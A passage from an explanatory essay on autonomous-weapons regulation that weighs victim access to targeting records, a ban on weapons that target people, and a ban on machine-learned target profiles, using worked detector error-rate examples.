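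**Access for victims** would expose errors that nobody in the army recognises. The villagers of Khashamir knew that Salem bin Ali Jaber had preached against al-Qaeda, but the observers of his meeting apparently did not. Relatives need a way to submit such evidence and to ask for information. The army would have to pay for staff, interpreters and perhaps compensation.

The military objection is stronger here than for internal records, because an enemy could submit invented claims and work out the profile from the answers, just as eight test cases would reveal the checkpoint gun's speed limit. A judge with security clearance could examine the file and tell the family what kind of target the weapon was meant to hit, what went wrong and which office was responsible, without revealing the sensor details. The army could release more after the war, as with minefield records. The December draft mentioned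 only internal investigations and gave relatives no part in them.

### Banning profiles of people

The Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots want states to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people. A ban would remove the need to argue over whether a proxy such as a rifle is good enough to identify a fighter. The UN human rights office adds that without a prohibition, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain such weapons.

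The December draft already suggested several measures, including restricting autonomous weapons to military objects. But it said only that states "should" do this, so a state could depart from it. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) called for another section of the draft, on reviews and reducing risk, to become legally binding.

Armies may answer that enemy soldiers on foot are usually lawful targets, and that an automatic gun could protect a small base from attackers at night. A ban would remove that option even where no civilian could be present. It would also do nothing about most of the mistaken strikes on vehicles and aircraft, because those weapons use profiles of objects. The Patriot's profile described a missile, but there were people inside the Tornado. The tanker munition's profile describes a lorry, but there were people beside the water tanker. If states adopted this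 ban without rules for profiles of objects, designers could still build a weapon that selects a car and kills its driver. The Red Cross doesn't treat the ban as sufficient and would restrict those weapons as well.

### Banning profiles that users cannot understand

Moyes proposed in 2019 to ban machine-learned profiles if commanders don't know the conditions that trigger them. The Red Cross would ban unpredictable weapons. These tests differ because a commander might predict that a detector will wrongly match one lorry in a hundred without knowing what causes the errors. The December draft also based its test on effects, prohibiting a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit them as the law requires.

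The difference determines whether most modern detectors are legal. In the area with four armoured vehicles and 16 civilian lorries, a simple heat profile that matches every warm engine is easy to understand, but 80% of its matches are civilian. If a learned detector found 95% of the armoured vehicles and wrongly matched 1% of the lorries, about 4% of its matches would be civilian. A ban on profiles people can't understand would prohibit the learned detector, although it is more accurate, and permit the heat profile unless another rule excluded it.

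But those figures for the learned detector hold only if the area resembles the test conditions. If unfamiliar ground raises its false-match rate from 1% to 20%, almost half its matches will be civilian, and a commander who doesn't know what triggers it is unlikely to expect the change. The radar detectors that had learned to recognise grass looked highly predictable until researchers changed the background.

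A test of effects is easier to defend if it requires evidence from surroundings like those of the mission and forbids using the weapon elsewhere. Armies would object that they often can't collect such evidence before entering enemy territory. But approving the weapon's use there without that evidence would mean accepting an unknown error rate.
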